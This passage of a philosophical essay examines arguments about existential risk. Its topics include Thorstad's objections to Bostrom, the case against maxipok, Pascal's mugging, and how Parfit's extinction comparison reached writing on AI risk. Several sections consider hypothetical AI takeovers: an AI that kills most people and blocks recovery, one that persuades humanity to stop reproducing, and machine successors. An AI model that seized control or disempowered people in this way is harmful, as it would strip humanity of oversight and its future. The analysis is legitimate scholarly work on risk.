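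Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire. In a preface to the online version, he says he had planned to analyse the timing from an impersonal perspective too, but left this for later work that "might never get done". His 2003 argument suggests that such an analysis would favour much longer delays, provided they reduced the risk.

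### How long the future is likely to be

Bostrom's smallest estimate is based on people living on Earth for a billion years, or ten million centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad accepts total utilitarianism and the use of expected value for the sake of argument, and asks how many of those centuries humanity should expect to survive.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of further centuries:

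(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

At a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to survive 0.8/0.2, or four, more centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it can expect 999. To expect ten million, one would have to assume a risk of about one in ten million per century.

Now suppose that someone removes all of this century's risk but cannot affect later centuries. Humanity is then certain to survive this century and can still expect four more, so its expected future rises from four centuries to five. If the risk had been 2 per cent in every century, the expected future would rise from 49 centuries to 50. Removing this century's risk adds one expected century in both cases, so a higher risk does not make removing it more valuable.

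Bostrom valued a cut of one millionth of a percentage point in existential risk at a hundred million lives. If a billion people are alive at a time and the risk stays constant at 20 per cent, the same cut is worth about 50 lives. This objection is particularly awkward for people who, like Bostrom, think the risk is high.

Thorstad considers whether the argument would succeed if later centuries were more valuable than earlier ones. If the value of a century increases with the square of the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. If value grows with the cube instead, as it might with steady expansion through space, the figure is about 60 times. Both gains are substantial but far below Bostrom's figures.

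The better reply is that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between acquiring the technology to destroy themselves and learning to control it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent per century during this period and much lower afterwards. The table shows Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the value of a century.

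| Later risk per century | Dangerous period of 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short, because otherwise humanity will probably not survive it whatever anyone does now. The risk afterward also has to be extremely low.

Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown either. He says appeals to growing wisdom lack detail. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled how richer societies might spend more on safety until the risk nearly disappears. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas most of the feared risks come from new technology. Colonies on nearby planets would help against asteroids but might not stop an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI, and people will not reach many other stars for millennia.

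He leaves open the possibility that AI itself will end the period of danger, which is the route Bostrom takes most seriously. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with the right goals could help people avoid war and counter new weapons. If so, building it could be a risk that humanity has to survive only once.

A defender of Bostrom need not be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose she gives a 99 per cent chance to a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, and a 1 per cent chance to two centuries at that risk followed by a risk of one in ten million. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160,000 centuries if the second possibility is true, and therefore about 1,600 centuries in expectation, even though she thinks it will probably achieve very little. Thorstad's argument is thus much stronger against someone who is nearly certain that the danger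 will last. Evidence that defences improve faster than the technologies they guard against would weaken his argument further, while a long record of defences falling behind would strengthen it.

### Whether to aim only at avoiding catastrophe

Preventing the loss of a potentially very long future is one way to affect its value, but people might also make it somewhat better or worse throughout. Maxipok does not account for this second possibility. Nick Beckstead urged Bostrom's readers to consider such changes in his 2013 essay *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument*. The research organisation Forethought has published a longer case against maxipok, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

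Its central example is a choice about world government. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century, and a strong world government would remove that risk. But the government would entrench authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If a future without the government is worth 1 when extinction is avoided, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Under maxipok, the right choice is the government because it lowers the risk of catastrophe, even though going without it is better.

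The comparison rests on separating two effects of an action. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Going from P₁ and K₁ to P₂ and K₂ changes expected value by

(P₂ − P₁)K₁ + P₂(K₂ − K₁).

In the example, the first term is a gain of 0.01 and the second is a loss of 0.05. The Maxipok rule works only when the second term is small. It would have to be small if likely futures were either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between, and nothing we did could change that. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this condition "Dichotomy".

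Bostrom has accepted that existential risk is a less useful concept if likely futures vary continuously in value. He suggests they may not, because many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". One argument for this is that people soon run out of ways to benefit from spending on themselves, but there is always more good to do. In a rich enough society, people with even a weak wish to do good could therefore devote most of their resources to it. Small differences between decent societies would then disappear in the long run.

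*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that rich people may pursue something else, spending everything on living longer, outdoing one another or building temples to a false god. A dictator could avoid hearing any moral argument that might change his mind. Space could also end up divided among groups with different values. If half of them used their resources in the best way and the others wasted theirs, the future would have about half its possible value, rather than almost none or almost all of it. Slightly increasing the better groups' share would make the future slightly better.

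Another defence of Maxipok is that a future can only be so good, and that many pleasant futures come close to that limit. A hundred billion free and happy people, living without war on a restored Earth, might already be nearly as good as anything possible. But suffering does not seem to have such a limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness is limited, even a tiny chance of an enormous hell could outweigh every good future. Extinction might then be better than survival, so Maxipok could not rely on this view.

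Maxipok could still be right if only a catastrophe had lasting effects. Governments and moral fashions usually pass, so a 5 per cent loss at every later time may be unrealistic. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most intellectual work, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies for changes. The first groups to settle distant star systems might also be able to defend them permanently. If such effects are possible, small differences in who holds power beforehand could last as long as civilisation does.

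Maxipok already calls for preventing a permanent tyranny that would waste most of the future, since that would be an existential catastrophe. The dispute is about lasting changes that are less than drastic, and about how predictable they are. A government can see that having fewer dangerous laboratories reduces risk, but it may not know whether a new global institution will make the next million years better or worse. Maxipok remains a reasonable rule of thumb when people cannot judge such effects, but the world-government example shows why it should not override a judgement they are able to make.

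### Tiny probabilities of vast value

The defence of Bostrom against Thorstad multiplied a 1 per cent chance by the value of a very long future. Someone could use the same method with a chance of one in a quadrillion. Bostrom concedes this difficulty in note 10 of his 2013 paper, and had earlier described it in a short dialogue.

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Before naming a reward, he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and would keep any promise he made. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). He values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, so when the mugger offers 10¹⁸ happy days, worth 100 in expectation, Pascal hands it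 over.

Pascal adds up happy days without limit and does not discount later ones, much as Bostrom's calculations add up lives. The mugger offers a finite reward, so the puzzle does not depend on paradoxes of infinity. Bostrom's 2013 calculation with 10⁵² lives and a tiny reduction in risk has the same form as the mugger's offer.

One reply is that Pascal should have lowered the probability as the promised reward rose, as he did when the mugger was offering money. Another is that refusing might be equally likely to bring an equally vast reward, which would cancel out the mugger's offer. Both replies are less convincing when the story involves the real future. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves the encounter to a pub, where the mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the remote ways everyday actions could affect it.

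A stricter response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But this can rule out actions that matter when many people take them. Suppose ten million people can each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. Together they would reduce it by ten percentage points, but if each ignores chances below one in a million, nobody will act. Putting an upper limit on value also defeats the mugger, but then the worth of saving humanity may depend on how much happiness distant aliens or ancient peoples enjoyed, which *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects as absurd.

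Bostrom's advice to reduce existential risk does not always depend on the mugger's reasoning. He reports a chance of catastrophe this century of at least 10 per cent, which few people would ignore in a medical decision. If a government could cut that risk by one percentage point, the calculation would involve no tiny probabilities. Bostrom uses tiny probabilities when he values cuts of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻²⁰. Someone can reject his conclusions from those calculations and still have ordinary reasons to act. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of sudden extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 of them in expectation, even if future generations count for nothing.

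## How Parfit's comparison entered writing on AI risk

Arguments for reducing the risk from AI can appeal to people now alive, to future generations, or to both. Parfit's comparison supports the appeal to future generations, but other writers had made that appeal before him. In 1982 the journalist Jonathan Schell described humanity's self-destruction as "a death in the cradle", a phrase quoted in The New York Review of Books' review of Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. A year later, Carl Sagan wrote that the gap between a nuclear war that kills several hundred million people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the death tolls suggest. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?*, Torres (2025) thinks Sagan was probably the first to calculate how many people the future could hold. If five billion people were alive at a time and each lived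 for a century, 500 trillion people would live over ten million years. A writer on AI who counts unborn generations may therefore have taken the idea from Schell or Sagan.

### From asteroids to AI

Jason Matheny's "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" (2007) examines the cost-effectiveness of protecting humanity from asteroids. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden list it with studies of climate change and pandemics that also invoked Parfit's reasoning. If they are right, Matheny used that reasoning six years before Bostrom quoted it, though Matheny may not have quoted the three outcomes. A summary of their work on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, makes the stronger claim that Parfit's argument has "driven" these studies.

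Bostrom knew Matheny's paper by 2013. He cites it for the point that even a small probability of existential catastrophe can matter a great deal, and again as one of the few scholarly treatments of the subject. Neither citation connects Matheny with the passage from Parfit, so they do not show that Bostrom found the passage through Matheny.

Matheny's estimate of the future is about 60 times smaller than Bostrom's estimate for the Earth. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses Matheny's assumption that 10 billion people could live at a time for another 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* existed. That gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. Bostrom's figure is 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, or 10¹⁸ years of life. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 1.6 million lives in expectation on Matheny's estimate,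 compared with 100 million on Bostrom's.

Alexandrie and Eden set out the long-run argument to challenge it. They argue that preventing extinction is not uniquely valuable in standard population models, because other shocks to the population can also affect later generations. Suppose that each generation's size is proportional to that of the previous one. A war that kills 99 per cent of people then leaves every later generation at 1 per cent of the size it would have had. The survivors' share of the future, r, is 0.01, and the difference between peace and near-extinction is 99 times the difference between near-extinction and extinction. Parfit is right only if the population recovers, as it might if the Earth's resources limit its size.

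Bostrom listed machine intelligence alongside nuclear holocaust as an existential risk as early as 2002, and he made it the subject of *Superintelligence* (2014). To explain how much is at stake in that book, he uses his own figure of 10⁵⁸ lives rather than Parfit's comparison. Torres takes the same figure from the book to describe the loss as a total utilitarian would see it.

Schubert and colleagues discuss both AI and Parfit in a 2019 article for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI and other technologies. They begin with the danger of advanced AI, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's forthcoming book, and then use Parfit's three outcomes to ask whether most people find extinction much worse than near-extinction.

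Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) combines the concerns of both of Parfit's groups. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes Ord's reasons for protecting the future as a mixture of classical utilitarianism and "ideal goods". The reviewer also introduces the book with Parfit's three outcomes, but this doesn't show that Ord quotes them. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) cites Ord, Parfit, Bostrom's 2003 paper and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) together for the claim that extinction would mean losing an enormous amount of welfare. This places both books in the same line of argument as Parfit, but someone can make the argument about lost welfare without comparing the deaths of 99 per cent of people with the deaths of 100 per cent.

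### Why the argument applies to AI

Parfit chose nuclear war as his example, but his reasoning applies to any cause of human extinction. He compares the sizes of two losses and gives no probability for either. Anyone deciding which danger to work on needs both. Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with human values. If each catastrophe would destroy the same future, the expected loss from AI is 100 times that from nuclear war.

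Ord's estimate for nuclear war is low because he thinks some people would probably survive one. Blasts and fires might kill 250 million people, and he considers a nuclear winter unlikely to kill everyone else, since New Zealand, for example, would probably keep most of its technology. Parfit's third outcome is therefore improbable with nuclear weapons, the ones he had in mind.

The reviewer objects that Ord's reasoning shifts concern towards speculative dangers such as rogue AI, and away from harms such as climate change that are already happening but would leave survivors. Ord himself says his case for AI risk is the most speculative he makes for any major risk. The objection is a strong one against anyone who lets the size of the loss make up for weak evidence of its probability. But someone can agree with Parfit about how bad extinction would be and still think Ord's estimate of 1 in 10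 is far too high.

Parfit's middle outcome is harder to apply to AI. After a nuclear war, the survivors can begin to rebuild. An AI that had killed 99 per cent of people might still be there, pursuing the same goals. If it prevented any recovery, r would be close to zero, and killing the last 1 per cent would add little to the loss beyond their own deaths, because humanity would already have lost its future when it permanently lost control of it.

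### What recent writers on AI rely on

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI researchers' estimates of the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which puts extinction and disempowerment in a single category. Some participants received a version of the question about people's inability to control AI, and others a version limited to the next 100 years. The wording is close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and researchers can answer without having an opinion on Parfit's comparison.

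*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers outcomes in which most or all humans are killed, so both of Parfit's wars would belong in the same category. It excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, on the grounds that sudden killing is arguably more urgent. Sidgwick's case, in which everyone refuses to have children, would therefore be outside its scope.

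Other authors appeal to expert opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so both a total utilitarian and someone who cares only about people now alive could sign it.

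*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) measures the stakes with a welfare function. The main model is Millian, which in economics means that it counts average welfare, and an extension considers a Benthamite function, which counts total welfare. If the population grows at a fixed rate n and the discount rate is ρ, counting total welfare is equivalent to discounting average welfare at ρ − n. With a discount rate of 2 per cent and growth of 1 per cent, a steady stream of average welfare is worth 100 times its first year under the Benthamite function, compared with 50 times under the Millian one. The paper's numerical results still hold with this adjustment as long as the decision to adopt risky AI does not affect population growth. That condition would fail if there were digital minds of the kind Bostrom describes, because AI would then largely determine the size of the population.

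*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Bostrom's 2013 paper, which includes Parfit's comparison, to help explain longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists often stress risks that could prevent future generations from being born, and many, including Ord, consider AI the greatest such risk this century. The 2026 paper challenges leading arguments for that belief. If the challenge succeeds, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more important, even if Bostrom is right about how great a loss an existential catastrophe would be.

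Of these discussions of extinction, only Torres's sets out Parfit's comparison, and Torres rejects his conclusion. Torres calls Parfit's position a "further-loss view" because it counts the absence of later generations as a loss beyond the suffering and deaths. Torres and Finneron-Burns both hold an "equivalence view", on which only the suffering and early deaths count. Torres still thinks an AI killing more than eight billion people would be unimaginably terrible. People who knew the end was coming might also suffer a despair that other disasters do not cause, because they could no longer tell one another that it was not the end of the world.

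Torres imagines an AI that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If the AI used good arguments and coerced nobody, a defender of the equivalence view would presumably not object. For Parfit, almost all of the loss would remain, as in Sidgwick's example.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, also spoke of people now alive when he warned in 2023 that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom counts the years of life they have left. These works are too few to show how often writers on AI cite Parfit, but they do show that writers can argue about extinction without citing him.

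### Machine successors

Parfit assumes in his comparison that nobody inherits the Earth after the last human dies, but an AI might. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and in a note he suggests taking "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Torres points out that a superintelligence could fit this definition, so it could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing "human extinction" in Bostrom's sense.

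It could still cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts a machine civilisation as technologically mature if it could rapidly invent whatever technologies it lacked, and he then asks whether its future would be dismally and irremediably flawed. Applied to a takeover, his categories give these results:

| Outcome of the takeover | Bostrom's category |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and the AI is too limited to count as intelligent life | Human extinction |
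| Everyone dies, and machines without consciousness build a wealthy civilisation | Flawed realisation |
| Everyone dies, and conscious machines have far worse lives than they could have had | Flawed realisation |
| Everyone dies, and conscious machines realise most of the possible value | Possibly no existential catastrophe |

Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use a narrower definition, which Torres quotes. They count our descendants, biological or not, as human if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Machines without consciousness would probably fail this test. A takeover by such machines would then be human extinction for Greaves and MacAskill but a flawed realisation for Bostrom, although all three could agree that it would be a disaster.

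Flourishing machines are a greater difficulty for the utilitarian argument. Let M be the value of their future, measured in the same units as human lives, and suppose that they inherit the Earth only if everyone dies. The gap between near-extinction and extinction, which was 0.01N + rF, becomes

0.01N + rF − M.

If M is large enough, a total utilitarian who gives machine lives equal weight must judge extinction better than near-extinction. Machines might carry on the sciences, but Parfit's other group, who value achievement, must decide whether a discovery still counts if nobody is conscious of having made it.

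People who debate AI already disagree about whether future generations must be human. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found four speakers who thought AI could carry Earth-originating life beyond the Earth. It also records the idea that future generations could be people, machines or hybrids. Torres warns that two people who say they want to avoid human extinction may have incompatible aims, because one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would welcome its replacement.

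### What Parfit's students and colleagues say

Ord has the clearest personal connection to Parfit. He studied under Parfit at Oxford and calls him his "mentor". When he was younger, Ord sometimes took comfort in the idea that the destruction of humanity might not be bad at all, since people who never exist cannot suffer. This is close to the person-affecting reasoning that Parfit attacked. Ord later came to believe that safeguarding the future could be our most important duty. Parfit may have influenced this change, but the fact that he taught Ord does not prove it.

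S. J. Beard recalls reading *Reasons and Persons* from cover to cover and choosing its part on future generations as a thesis topic in Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview with an accompanying article. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, was then hiring a researcher in population ethics. Beard got the job, "stumbled" into the existential-risk community and later moved to a similar centre in Cambridge. The hosts say that Parfit's writing motivated the modern existential-risk movement, but Beard's story supports a narrower claim, that Parfit's work on population ethics led one philosopher to a community that already existed.

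The EA Forum entry *Derek Parfit* makes another broad claim, that Parfit's insight about extinction motivated many effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It names no one as an example, though it calls Ord and Jeff McMahan his "disciples". It also quotes a 2015 talk in which Parfit praised student groups for relieving poverty, which he thought was the greatest moral problem rich people were likely to face. He planned another book on practical questions, including poverty and existential risk, but died before writing it.

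*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), an essay in Spanish, presents Bostrom's research programme as founded on the work of Parfit and the German philosopher Hans Jonas. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003 do not cite Parfit, so for those years the claimed link to Parfit rests on a resemblance between their ideas. The essay also attributes Parfit's conclusion about extinction to the total principle, which Parfit rejected.
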